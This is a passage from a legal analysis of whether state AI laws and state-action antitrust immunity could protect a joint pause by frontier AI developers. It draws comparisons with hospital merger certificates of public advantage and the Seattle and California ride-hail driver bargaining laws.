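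All three frontier laws also contain a savings clause, which preserves duties under other laws. The clause in SB 53 provides that the Act's duties "shall not be construed to relieve any party from any duties or obligations" imposed by other law, which includes Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The clause would not necessarily defeat a state policy of displacing competition elsewhere in the statute. But without such a policy, the clause makes it harder for developers to argue that the legislature implied an exemption.

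### Readings that would help developers

The best argument for immunity under the three frontier laws probably rests on the phrase "industry-consensus best practices". A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to incorporating these practices. Suppose the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed that good practice was to stop training any model that scored above a certain level on a test, and each wrote that rule into its framework. They could then argue that the state had adopted the industry's rule as its own.

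The argument has two weaknesses. The state has not chosen the rule, because a company has to explain its approach to industry practices but does not have to adopt them. No official would have examined the threshold either, so the result would be a hybrid restraint like the one in *Midcal*.

The definition of a "person" in the New York and Illinois laws does not make agreements between developers lawful. The definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and a frontier developer is a person that trains a frontier model, so several companies might argue that the law treats them as one developer with a single framework. But the definition only determines who has to comply with the law, and companies that train competing models separately are not acting in concert to train a model.

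New York's office may also consider extra reporting requirements that cover "sharing plans and protocols". This could mean plans that developers share with the office, or their procedures for sharing safety information with others. Even if the office could require developers to share safety information with one another, that would not be a pause. Under *Phoebe Putney*, a power to require reports would not ordinarily lead to an agreement to stop work.

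New York's filing requirement looks more like control over the market because it resembles a licence. Under the RAISE Act, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. However, the Act does not authorise the office to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office may ask for more information. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement.

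Cities have little room to order a pause themselves. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's law reserves frontier-model regulation to the state, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the law's main differences from the shared template.

### How the frontier laws could support a unilateral pause

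The reporting laws could still make a pause easier without any immunity. A developer could promise in its framework to stop training whenever one of its own models crossed a set threshold. A developer that broke this promise could face a penalty, and in Illinois an auditor would check compliance every year from 2028. The penalty would give rivals more reason to believe the promise, which would strengthen the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's plan.

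But the promise would be weak in other ways. A developer could rewrite its framework before crossing the threshold, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An annual audit might discover a violation only after the developer had released the model.

The legal risk would rise if each company promised to stop only if its rivals made the same promise. Plaintiffs could then present the published frameworks as offers and acceptances, much as the *Buist* plaintiffs do with the executives' public statements. Companies could answer that state law required them to publish their frameworks, but that would not explain why they had all chosen the same condition.

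### Colorado's consumer protection law

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law was about discrimination, not catastrophic risk, though the state is sometimes grouped with the frontier states because of it. Colorado repealed the law on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or medical care.

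Developers must give businesses that use these systems documents describing the systems' intended uses, training data and known limitations. The businesses must tell consumers when they use such a system, explain unfavourable decisions and let people request human review. Safety information therefore passes from a supplier to its customers, and the law does not require competing developers to coordinate.

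The revision also reduced what the state can examine. It removed the duties to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, assess a system's impact and adopt a risk management policy, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The attorney general can make rules on how businesses explain unfavourable decisions, and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions neither state approval of AI models nor agreements between competitors.

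The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026). The outcome of the lawsuit should not matter for a safety agreement, since the law would not protect one even if it survived in full.

### Approved tests in Texas

Among enacted state laws, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, most resembles active supervision. It forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as designing an AI system to encourage suicide or crime. The attorney general enforces these bans but cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The state therefore has little control over training, where many proposed pauses would begin.

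The same Act created a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies can test AI systems while the state suspends some of its rules. It allows a company to "obtain legal protection and limited access to the market in this state". An applicant must describe its system, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. The Texas Department of Information Resources and any agency that would normally regulate the business must approve the test before it begins. A test can last up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause, and the company must report every quarter on the system's performance and risks.

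Suppose three developers apply to test their models together, and their plan for limiting harm includes a promise that none of them will release a model that fails the tests. If the department approved the application, the developers could cite an official decision, a time limit and regular reports. This would be better evidence of state supervision than the title insurers had in *Ticor*, where rates took effect because officials did nothing.

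The developers would still have trouble showing clear articulation. The legislature created the sandbox to let companies try new products with fewer licences, which normally brings more products to market. A joint promise to withhold products is not the ordinary result of permission to test them. The "legal protection" also covers only state law, so Texas officials can't punish a company for breaking rules that the state has waived, but a subscriber could still sue under the Sherman Act.

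Supervision would also be incomplete. Before approving a test, officials would have considered its effects on consumers, privacy and safety, but the Act does not direct them to consider its effects on competition. If they later removed a company from the sandbox, the company would lose its permission to test without a licence, but its promise to the other developers could continue. To supervise a pause, officials would need power over that promise.

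Two other provisions of the Act suggest that Texas did not mean to exempt participants from federal law. Applicants must prove that they comply with federal AI laws, and an agency can recommend removing a company whose system "violates any federal law or regulation". Neither provision supports immunity for developers, but they don't settle the question, because antitrust law is not specifically an AI law and an agreement between companies is not a violation by an AI system.

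The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, which the Act also created, could not supply the missing supervision because it cannot "adopt rules or promulgate guidance that is binding for any entity". Elected leaders appoint its seven members from the public, so it would probably avoid the conflict of interest in the dental case. Its duties include looking for regulatory capture and undue influence by technology companies, so it could plausibly criticize a pause that leading developers had proposed, but it could not veto one.

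### Contracts with the state in Utah

Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign regulatory mitigation agreements with individual companies that want to try out an AI product. An agreement can limit who uses the product and require safeguards. In return, the company can receive relief such as lower fines or time to correct a violation before the state penalises it.

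The state is a party to each agreement, so officials have a more direct role than in a reporting system. Developers might use these agreements to create a version of Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor plan, with Utah as the auditor. Each developer would promise the office, in a separate agreement, not to release a model that failed a specified test, and would sign nothing with its rivals.

Whether this arrangement needed immunity would depend on who designed it. If the office wrote the terms and negotiated separately with each company, the developers could cite *Fisher* to argue that they had not agreed with one another. But *Fisher* involved a rent ordinance that landlords had to obey, while a company can refuse a mitigation agreement. If the companies settled the terms together and then asked Utah to sign, a court could find that they had conspired, even though each signed a separate contract.

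The developers would then need a state policy of displacing competition, and Utah's programme is a poor source for one because it exists to help companies introduce products under lighter state regulation. An official could not create a policy of keeping products off the market by signing an agreement, just as the commissions that regulated the truckers in *Southern Motor Carriers* could not have created immunity by themselves. Relief from Utah's penalties would not remove federal liability either.

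### How the laws compare

| Law | Authorises displacing competition? | State review of substance? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No. Its findings favour "competition". | No. Cal OES "shall review" incident reports but cannot stop or change conduct. | No immunity |
| New York, RAISE Act | No. It contains the same finding. | No. The office can make rules and require filings but cannot approve or block a pause. | No immunity |
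| Illinois, SB 315 | No. It sets duties for individual developers. | No. Private auditors check compliance, and officials receive their reports. | No immunity |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No sign of this in the official summary. | No. The attorney general enforces consumer protections. | No immunity |
| Texas, HB 149 | No. The sandbox offers "limited access to the market". | In part. Officials approve each test but do not supervise agreements between rivals. | No immunity |
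| Utah, mitigation agreements | Probably not. They ease state rules for individual companies. | In part. The office negotiates terms, but for a different purpose. | Immunity unlikely |

The three frontier laws have the same gap because they share a template. Engine, a group that represents startups, observes in its survey *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that this uniformity may suit the largest developers. It certainly makes compliance easier for them, but a company that sought immunity in New York or Illinois after finding none in California would meet nearly the same obstacles.

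### What New York would have to add

Among the states with frontier AI laws, New York comes closest to meeting the tests. Its office can make rules, belongs to a department that already supervises financial companies, and can recover its costs from large frontier developers. Texas's regulatory sandbox has a better procedure for approving individual projects, but the legislature would have to give it almost the opposite purpose.

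The New York office could not solve the problem by making a rule, because its rules must implement the RAISE Act, which contains no policy on joint pauses. Mississippi's legislature had decided that an agency should set trucking rates, but New York's has made no such decision about the pace of AI development.

The legislature would therefore have to add something like the hypothetical delay clause, with a finding about the dangers of competition. It could keep the existing finding that transparency advances competition, since a state can promote competition in most respects and still restrict it in one, but it would need to make that exception clear.

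The office would also need the power to approve, change and end each agreement. Developers would have to report failed capability tests immediately, even if nobody had been hurt. The Act's public-records exemption covers incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use. The legislature would probably want to extend it to test results and other trade secrets that developers submitted with a proposed pause.

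Finally, the legislature should amend the savings clause so that it does not appear to preserve antitrust liability for agreements the office has approved, but this would not be enough without the office's new powers. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity*, a commentary on California's ride-hail law, relies on *Parker* to argue that even an explicit declaration of exemption cannot replace a real regulatory programme.

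These changes would turn a disclosure law into a system for approving restraints on competition. Legislators who supported the RAISE Act because it left release decisions to the companies might not support that.

### Has anyone proposed using the doctrine for AI?

No known bill or published proposal would protect AI developers through state-action immunity. Lawyers who have written about the antitrust risks of AI safety agreements have mostly looked to federal law for a solution. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC explain when a court might judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be an Act of Congress requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, but considers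 this unlikely in the near term. Felstead does not discuss immunity under state law.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* also stays within ordinary antitrust law. The companies have focused on federal action too. Before Amodei requested a waiver, Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules on safety collaboration, as Lawfare reported.

The lack of a state proposal does not mean that lawyers have considered and rejected the idea. A federal solution is more obvious for companies that sell the same models throughout the country, and most state AI laws are too new to have produced much litigation. Felstead's conditions for a federal solution, that the protection be narrow and not become a cover for ordinary collusion, would also suit a state one. States have already tried to write such protections for hospitals and ride-hail drivers, so a legislature drafting one for AI would have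 to start from those laws.

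## What do state-approved hospital mergers show about supervision?

Several states have let competing hospitals merge and then supervised the merged company for years, much as a state AI office would have to supervise a pause. States call this approval a certificate of public advantage (COPA). In some places the supervision kept prices down. But hospitals found ways to profit from what officials did not control, and some persuaded legislatures to end the supervision after they had merged.

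### How a certificate works

Wisconsin passed the first certificate of public advantage (COPA) law in 1991, and 24 other states followed. *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 25 had repealed their laws by 2024. Hospitals have completed ten mergers under these laws. Seven of them combined the only two general hospitals in an area, according to a 2022 staff paper, *FTC Policy Perspectives on Certificates of Public Advantage*.

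Tennessee's Hospital Cooperation Act of 1993 sets out a typical procedure. Hospitals apply to the state health department and describe the benefits they expect from merging. The department can approve the merger only if the attorney general agrees and the likely benefits outweigh the harm from reduced competition.

The state then sets conditions. Every COPA has limited either price increases or profit margins, and many also include quality targets, spending commitments and bans on certain contract terms with insurers. The hospitals report regularly to officials, who may hire an independent monitor. Each year Tennessee's department decides whether the merger still benefits the public. If a state decides it does not, it can tighten the conditions or withdraw the certificate, but withdrawing it does not separate hospitals that have already combined their staff and buildings.

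COPA laws are written to meet both *Midcal* requirements. To meet the clear articulation requirement, they expressly let officials approve mergers that reduce competition, whereas the Georgia law in *Phoebe Putney* gave hospital authorities only ordinary corporate powers. To meet the active supervision requirement, they have officials review the merger in advance and keep control over its conditions afterwards.

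The protection covers only what the statute allows. In 2020 South Carolina's health department extended a certificate of public advantage (COPA) from the 1990s to cover the purchase of more hospital facilities around Columbia. A rival hospital sued, and a state administrative court ruled that the extension went beyond the purposes of the COPA law. The buyer then dropped the purchase. An AI office that extended an approved pause to cover a new kind of restraint could face a similar challenge.

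### Mission Health after North Carolina repealed its law

Memorial Mission and St. Joseph's were the only two general hospitals in Asheville, North Carolina. They began cooperating under a COPA in 1995 and merged in 1998 as Mission Health. That year Mission handled 87 per cent of hospital admissions in its home county.

North Carolina capped Mission's costs, its profit margin and the share of local doctors it could employ. Over any three years, its operating margin could be at most one percentage point above the typical margin of comparable hospitals. A margin cap does not directly limit prices, because a hospital whose costs rise can charge more and still earn the same margin.

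Mission lobbied against the law, and the legislature repealed it in 2015. The FTC dates the end of supervision to September 2016, while Chun and colleagues date it to January 2018. By then, antitrust enforcers could not practically undo the 1998 merger, so nothing replaced the state's control. In *To Oversee or Not to Oversee*, Fuse Brown (2019) warned that hospitals could use COPAs as a long-term strategy to gain an unregulated monopoly.

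In 2019 HCA Healthcare, a national for-profit company, bought Mission. North Carolina had approved the original COPA partly to prevent such a purchase. The attorney general attached conditions to the sale, but none dealt with competition, according to The Source on Healthcare's *HCA Healthcare and Mission Health Face Wave of Lawsuits for Anticompetitive Contracting*. Andrew R. Jones of the Asheville Watchdog reported that, according to an academic study of the sale, any lasting improvement by HCA at the hospital was hard to identify.

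Whoriskey (2026) reported in *Same Knee Surgery, Twice the Price* that a knee replacement that year cost about $40,000 at Mission and about $16,000 at a hospital little more than an hour's drive away, under the same insurance plan. Comparing one procedure at two hospitals cannot show how much of the gap the merger caused, but Mission's lack of competition gives it more power to demand a high price.

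Lawsuits have only partly replaced the lost supervision. HCA and Mission settled antitrust suits brought by local counties and cities in August 2025. In September 2026 a state judge refused to let patients sue as a class, which HCA's law firm, Simpson Thacher (2026), called a major victory. The attorney general has also sued HCA, and by October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the purchase agreement (North Carolina Health News, 2026).

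### Ballad Health and its monitor

Ballad Health has operated under closer supervision than Mission did. The two largest hospital systems in northeast Tennessee merged to form Ballad in 2018. Their territory extended into Virginia, so both states had to approve the merger, and both still review it every year.

Ballad must spend $308 million over ten years on services such as rural, children's and mental health care. The increases in its list prices since the merger must not exceed a measure of inflation. Tennessee also grades it on access to care, population health, quality and compliance with economic conditions.

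For years the grades barely reflected how well the hospitals treated patients. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that Ballad kept receiving A grades while missing state targets in about 50 areas, including surgical complications and emergency-room speed. Only 5 per cent of the final score depended on quality of care.

Tennessee revised its conditions in January 2025 and raised the weight of quality improvements from 20 to 40 per cent of the score. It gave Ballad no numerical score for the year to June 2025 because the rules had changed partway through. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) concluded that the merger still benefits the public.

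The COPA Monitor's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) found that Ballad had obeyed its price limits. Compared with 2017, the year before the merger, Ballad did better on 10 of 18 quality targets and worse on seven. The remaining target had no earlier figure. Pressure ulcers fell by more than 80 per cent, but the share of patients willing to recommend Ballad's hospitals fell from 73.7 per cent in 2017 to 60.5 per cent in 2025.

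These figures mostly compare Ballad with its own past, so they cannot show what the merger caused. The few comparisons with similar counties suggest that some of the improvement would have happened without the merger. For example, between 2014 and 2024, the share of mothers who smoked during pregnancy fell from about 25 to 8.9 per cent in Ballad's Tennessee counties and from 22.6 to 8.0 per cent in the comparison counties.

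The monitor also depends heavily on Ballad for information. Ballad's internal auditors check its required spending, and the monitor reviews their work. The monitor used Ballad's data to judge whether Ballad employed too many of the area's specialists. Because no suppliers had complained, the monitor concluded that Ballad had treated them properly. No patients came to three planned listening sessions. Roughly 300 patients received a survey instead, and about 40 answered it.

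Officials still used their powers. After the year ended, Ballad asked to count extra overhead and employee pay towards its commitments. Tennessee's health commissioner refused part of the request, and the monitor removed almost $1 million from the total. The monitor also compared Ballad's investment in buildings and equipment with an outside benchmark. Ballad's investment averaged 77 per cent of its depreciation (the yearly loss in value of its existing assets) from 2019 to 2024, while large rural systems averaged 103 per cent from 2019 to 2023.

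Tennessee argues that the merger preserved small rural hospitals that were in danger of closing, while the COPA controlled prices. Since the merger, Ballad has reopened a hospital in Lee County, Virginia. It reported $45.2 million in efficiency savings for the year to June 2025 and provided $65.8 million in charity care, above the required baseline of $45.5 million. The FTC doubts that hospitals need to merge to survive. It found that the hospitals in the last four COPA mergers it investigated had enough money to continue independently.

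### Cabell Huntington's weakened supervisor

In 2016, West Virginia approved a merger of Huntington's two hospitals, Cabell Huntington and St. Mary's, and they completed it in May 2018. The West Virginia Health Care Authority had to review their prices against a benchmark based on similar hospitals. The hospitals also had to keep St. Mary's open as a separate general hospital for at least seven years.

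Soon after the authority's salaried board approved the merger, the legislature abolished the board and halved the authority's funding. The staff who had evaluated the merger lost their jobs, and the previously independent authority came under the control of a larger state department. The authority still had to supervise the hospitals, but with far fewer people.

The cuts left the merger's conditions unchanged but may have weakened its immunity. Under *Ticor*, the state must actually supervise, so hospitals could lose immunity if the authority stopped reviewing their prices. No court has decided whether that happened in Huntington. The FTC expected the COPA to end in 2024, and Chun and colleagues expected it to end in 2025.

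### What happened to prices

In their paper, FTC staff urge states not to use COPAs, relying largely on studies of four older mergers. At an FTC workshop in 2019, Lien Tran presented an early study of Mission based on the cost reports that hospitals file with the federal government. Garmon and Bhatt's *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* (2022) later examined four mergers, comparing each merged system with a weighted combination of other hospital systems in the same state to estimate what would have happened without the merger.

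The table gives the results as the FTC reports them. Each figure is a change in inpatient prices relative to similar hospitals.

| Hospital and years studied | Under supervision | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mission, North Carolina, 1996–2008 | Up at least 20 per cent | Not covered |
| Mission, later study | Up 25 per cent on average | Up at least 38 per cent |
| Benefis, Montana, 1992–2013 | No clear difference | Up at least 20 per cent |
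| Southern Maine Medical Center, 2003–2018 | Up 8 to 13 per cent, not statistically significant | Up almost 50 per cent |
| Maine Medical Center, 2003–2018 | Up 38 per cent | Up 62 per cent |
| Palmetto, South Carolina, 1992–2008 | No larger rise than elsewhere | Not covered |

MaineHealth bought Southern Maine Medical Center in 2009. The state limited that hospital's margin to 3 per cent but put no conditions on Maine Medical Center, MaineHealth's main hospital, 20 miles away. Prices rose sharply at Maine Medical Center, which suggests that MaineHealth used its new market power where the state had not restricted it.

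Garmon and Bhatt concluded that a well-designed certificate of public advantage (COPA) can control prices without competition, but that hospitals evaded the rules under two of the four COPAs they studied. Benefis is the best example of effective supervision. Montana capped its revenue, and its prices stayed close to those of hospitals that still had one competitor. But Benefis lobbied to end its COPA, and the legislature agreed in 2007 despite the attorney general's objections. Palmetto is weaker evidence for supervision because it still had local competitors, which may have kept its prices down.

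Prices rose after supervision ended in all three places where researchers could check. Prices at Mission rose before HCA bought the hospital, so the change to for-profit ownership does not explain that increase. However, four mergers are a small sample, and the studies mostly cover inpatient prices.

### When a price cap lowers quality

Chun and colleagues tested whether price limits harm patients in other ways. They compared 39 hospitals in supervised mergers with 166 hospitals in mergers without such conditions, weighting the second group to match the first on market concentration. They used another 266 hospitals that did not merge to estimate what would have happened without a merger. The data run from 1996 to 2022, and the study follows each merger for four years.

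Prices fell by 7.3 per cent after supervised mergers, relative to hospitals that did not merge, and rose by 6 per cent after other mergers. But the share of patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.8 percentage points after supervised mergers and by 0.5 points after other mergers, from an average of about 13.8 per cent. The difference in mortality between the two groups was statistically significant for heart attacks and heart failure, and among hospitals whose mergers produced the most concentrated markets, but not overall.

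The researchers explain this with a simple model. A hospital that cannot raise its price above a cap chooses quality to maximise profit, which gives

quality = [e / (1 + e)] × (cap − c) / d

Here *e* measures how strongly patients respond to quality, *c* is the basic cost of treating a patient, and *d* is the extra cost of each unit of quality. A merger lowers *e* because patients have fewer other hospitals to choose from. A tighter cap reduces the profit from attracting another patient. Both changes lead the hospital to choose lower quality.

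One of the study's seven supervised mergers, Phoebe Putney, never had a COPA, and four others took place in 2018 or 2020, so the years after them include the pandemic. Mission is not in the sample because it merged too early. The study also ends before the price increases that followed repeal elsewhere, which helps explain why it finds better results on prices than the FTC does. However, *Hospital mergers and antitrust immunity* (Garmon and Kmitch, 2018) also found lower quality after the Phoebe Putney merger.

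Chun and colleagues estimate that supervised mergers saved $551 million a year in spending but led to deaths valued at $575 million a year, and they conclude that certificates of public advantage (COPAs) are a poor substitute for antitrust enforcement. However, the savings are relative to unsupervised mergers, while the deaths are relative to no merger at all, so the estimate does not show that supervised mergers had worse results than unsupervised ones would have.

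States continue to consider new mergers despite this evidence. In October 2025, Indiana's health department was considering a merger application from Union Health and Terre Haute Regional Hospital under a law the state passed in 2021.

### Lessons for supervising AI developers

The lessons below are inferences from hospitals.

A state has the most control before it approves an agreement. North Carolina could have refused the Mission merger, but years later it could not easily restore two competing hospitals. AI developers would remain separate companies during a pause, but they might share research, test results or launch plans, and the state could not undo that. A state office should therefore decide, before talks begin, what the developers may exchange.

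Supervision can also end while the harm it was meant to prevent is still possible. Mission and Benefis lobbied successfully against their supervision, and MaineHealth's expired after six years. An AI statute could reduce this risk by ending permission to pause whenever supervision ends. Developers who continued the pause would then lose their immunity and face treble damages, which would give them a reason to support the office's funding. Funding the office through developer fees would protect it less, because the legislature could repeal the fees as easily as West Virginia cut its authority's budget.

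The monitor of Ballad Health, a hospital system formed by a state-approved merger, shows how a supervisor can become dependent on the company it supervises. An AI office that received only summaries of developers' tests would be dependent in the same way. A lack of complaints from customers or smaller developers would be poor evidence that a pause was harmless, since they might not know what they had lost.

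The office would also have to monitor prices and service quality, which the pause does not restrict. During a joint delay in releasing new models, developers would face less pressure to keep prices low or make their existing products more reliable. Each could raise its prices without any agreement to do so, just as MaineHealth raised prices at the hospital that the state's restrictions did not cover. Officials could require developers to report on both, and count higher prices or worse service against renewing the pause.

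### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals serve mostly local patients, so the officials who approve a merger answer to many of the people it will affect. Ballad's merger needed approval from two states because its territory crosses just one state border. AI developers sell the same models throughout the country, so most customers affected by a pause would live outside the state that approved it.

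A pause is also easier to reverse than a merger. When it ends, each developer still has its own staff, computers and models, and can compete again. The FTC's strongest objection to COPAs, that they leave behind a permanent monopoly, therefore applies less to a short pause. It would apply more to one that lasted long enough to drive smaller developers out of business.

The benefits of a pause would be much harder to measure than hospital prices. Researchers could compare Mission with similar hospitals that had not merged, but if every leading developer joined a pause, there would be no similar developers to compare them with. If no disaster followed, officials could not easily tell whether the pause had prevented one or had never been necessary. They would have to judge the pause mainly by test results and by whether developers used the time to make their models safer.

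Supervisors of hospital prices can also work slowly, because an insurer can recover an overcharge later. Ballad's monitor reported almost eight months after the financial year ended, and the health department published its conclusion about two months later, in April 2026. By then, a developer that had broken a pause could have trained and released a dangerous model, and compensation could not reverse a catastrophe the model caused.

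## What does the ride-hail bargaining dispute show about new technology markets?

A state law written for an old industry may not protect agreements in a new one, even if a public official reviews them. In 2015 Seattle let Uber and Lyft drivers bargain jointly over pay, relying on a Washington law older than ride-hail apps. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2018 that state-action immunity did not cover the plan. Massachusetts and California have since passed state laws to fix the problem, but no court is known to have tested them.

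The drivers need protection from antitrust law because most of them are independent contractors. Federal law exempts employees' unions from antitrust rules, but it treats each contractor as a separate business. If contractors agree on what they will charge or accept, that is price fixing among competitors.

### Seattle's ordinance

The ordinance applied to companies that connect independent drivers with passengers. An organisation that wanted to represent the drivers first needed approval from the city's director of finance and administrative services. Once approved, it could demand drivers' contact details from a company. If a majority of that company's qualifying drivers signed up, the director certified the organisation as the only representative for all of them.

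The company then had to bargain over safety equipment, background checks, working conditions and "the nature and amount of payments" between itself and the drivers. If the two sides could not agree, either could ask for an arbitrator to propose terms.

No agreement took effect until the director approved it. The director could gather evidence and hold hearings, and had to decide whether the agreement promoted safe, reliable and economical transport. The director could also send an agreement back with reasons or withdraw approval later. These powers were stronger than those Oregon's officials had over hospital peer review in *Patrick*.

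In March 2017 the Teamsters union told Uber and Lyft that it wanted to represent their drivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, sued before any bargaining had begun. It argued that the ordinance authorised price-fixing and that the Sherman Act therefore preempted it. The city claimed state-action immunity.

A federal district judge agreed with the city. Docket Report (2017), a legal blog, quotes the judge's finding that Washington had authorised cities to use anticompetitive means to make for-hire transport safe, reliable and stable. The Chamber appealed, and in September 2017 it won an injunction, according to the timeline in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*.

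### Why the Ninth Circuit rejected immunity

In May 2018 a unanimous panel reversed. It held that the city had met neither of the *Midcal* requirements.

On clear articulation, the court distinguished the fare a passenger pays for a ride from the fee a driver pays Uber or Lyft for finding the passenger. Washington's statutes let cities license for-hire vehicles, limit entry to the business and control fares, but did not mention the fees drivers pay for referrals. The court applied *Phoebe Putney* and concluded that joint bargaining over those fees was not an ordinary result of the power to regulate passenger transport. Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) describes what the ordinance allowed as price-fixing "by private cartels of independent-contractor drivers".

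The city's reading had some basis, since referral fees affect what drivers earn and therefore how many offer rides. But by that reasoning, a power to regulate any service would also cover price-fixing among the businesses that supply it. Washington's legislature also passed the main provision in 1996, before there was a market in app-based referrals for it to consider.

The same provision declared that the legislature intended cities to regulate for-hire transport "without liability under federal antitrust laws". The Ninth Circuit held that this apparent exemption did not save the ordinance, because under *Parker* a state cannot make an antitrust violation lawful by declaring it lawful. The court still looked for a state policy of replacing competition over referral fees, and found none.

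Seattle argued that its programme did not need active supervision, relying on the rule in *Hallie* that exempts cities. The court answered that the rule covers a city's own conduct, and here private parties would set the prices. Supervision therefore had to come from the state, so the director's powers did not count, however carefully a director might have used them. Washington State had no role in the programme.

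The panel did not decide whether the ordinance violated the Sherman Act. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the ordinance was unlawful unless the city could show that the price-fixing was consistent with antitrust principles. The panel also rejected the Chamber's claim that federal labour law preempted the ordinance.

Fourteen states asked the court to rehear the case, but it did not change its decision. In a brief published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2020), the states took no position on the ordinance but objected that the panel had demanded more detailed statutes, and more state involvement in city regulation, than the Supreme Court requires. *Omni* gives the first objection some support, because general zoning laws were enough in that case. But unlike zoning, which directly restricts billboards, a power over fares does not directly restrict referral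 fees.

Seattle later removed pay from the list of bargaining subjects. In 2020 the city set minimum pay for ride-hail drivers itself, and Washington's legislature adopted statewide minimums in 2022. Under *Fisher*, companies that obey such a rule need no immunity.

### Massachusetts and California act as states

Massachusetts voters approved a bargaining system for ride-hail drivers in November 2024. The state's labour department runs it, and the labour secretary must approve negotiated terms. Massachusetts therefore has a state law on this kind of bargaining and a state official who reviews the results, both of which Seattle lacked. Even so, *Question 3*, a study of the ballot measure by Tufts University's Center for State Policy Analysis, predicted serious legal challenges. In the Secretary of the Commonwealth's voter guide, opponents warned that riders would pay more.

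California followed with AB 1340, which Governor Newsom signed on 3 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025) reports that the two companies dropped their opposition in August as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry. The Service Employees International Union, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that it would let drivers bargain without fear of antitrust liability. *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, quotes opponents who objected to the loss of drivers' privacy, the low level of support a union would need and the likely effect on fares, but did not raise antitrust law.

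Seattle's system worked company by company, but AB 1340 covers the whole industry. A union can be certified with support from 30 per cent of active drivers, unless opponents or a rival union gather enough support to force an election. The certified union then bargains with the companies that together provide at least 95 per cent of the state's rides. Companies with 80 per cent of the rides, including the two largest, must accept an agreement before it can bind the others.

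The law also limits what the companies may settle together. Each keeps "exclusive control" over its own pricing, software and areas of service. An arbitrator can make binding recommendations on subjects such as paid leave and appeals by drivers removed from a company's app, but recommendations on earnings above the minimums that voters set in 2020 are not binding.

### The supervision clauses in AB 1340

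The reviewer is the Public Employment Relations Board, a state agency that resolves labour disputes. Under section 7470.17 of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), the board's general counsel, its chief lawyer, must determine whether a proposed agreement meets five conditions:

- It covers the required subjects, except those that both sides have waived.
- It contains no prohibited terms, such as a cut in drivers' guaranteed minimums.
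- It "advances the public policy goals" stated in the Act.
- It "will not have anticompetitive effects on the industry beyond those contemplated by this act".
- It "was the product of fair, arm's-length negotiation or arbitration".

The general counsel may "gather and consider any necessary additional evidence" and normally has 60 days to recommend approval or disapproval, with written reasons. The board then has 21 days to issue "a final order that approves or disapproves the agreement". Agreements and later amendments bind the parties only once the board has approved them. Nothing in the clause brings an agreement into force if the board misses its deadline, which avoids the approval by silence that caused trouble in *Ticor*.

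The Act provides for less supervision after approval. It has no clause that lets the board rewrite an agreement or withdraw approval during the agreement's three-to-five-year term. When the term ends, the old conditions stay in force until the board approves a new agreement. If bargaining stalled, prices that officials had approved years earlier could continue without a new review.

| | Seattle's ordinance | AB 1340 |
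|---|---|---|
| Who authorised joint bargaining? | The city council | The state legislature |
| Did state law address this kind of bargaining? | No, it addressed passenger transport | Yes |
| Who reviews agreements? | A city official | A state labour board |
| Must the reviewer consider competition? | Not expressly; the test was safe, reliable and economical transport | Yes |
| Can the reviewer withdraw approval? | Yes | The Act contains no such power |

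### Is this immunity by declaration?

AB 1340 states that "the state action antitrust exemption" applies to drivers, their organisations and ride-hail companies when they take part in activities that the law authorises or regulates. Aaron Gott, an antitrust lawyer at Bona Law, argues on Mondaq that California has merely declared this immunity. Gott says the clear-articulation test requires a state to replace competition with regulation, whereas California has only tried to replace antitrust law with an exemption. Gott accepts that the state could regulate drivers' pay directly, but not that it could let private parties fix the pay and then call the result state policy.

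The enacted law's third and fourth conditions require assessments of an agreement's competitive effects and of whether it advances state policy. This contradicts Gott's further argument that the board's role is procedural and that nothing in the law directs it to make either assessment. A better criticism is that the fourth condition requires the general counsel to look for effects "beyond those contemplated" but does not specify how much harm to competition the legislature contemplated. A labour board may also have little experience in judging how a pay agreement affects fares or new companies.

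In a second article on Mondaq, Gott argues that the Sherman Act preempts AB 1340 and that a court could strike down the law before any agreement exists. Gott considers the law a hybrid restraint that fails the *Rice* test for state statutes, because the state would permit independent drivers to set prices jointly. Gott adds that involving a state agency would not remove the conflict.

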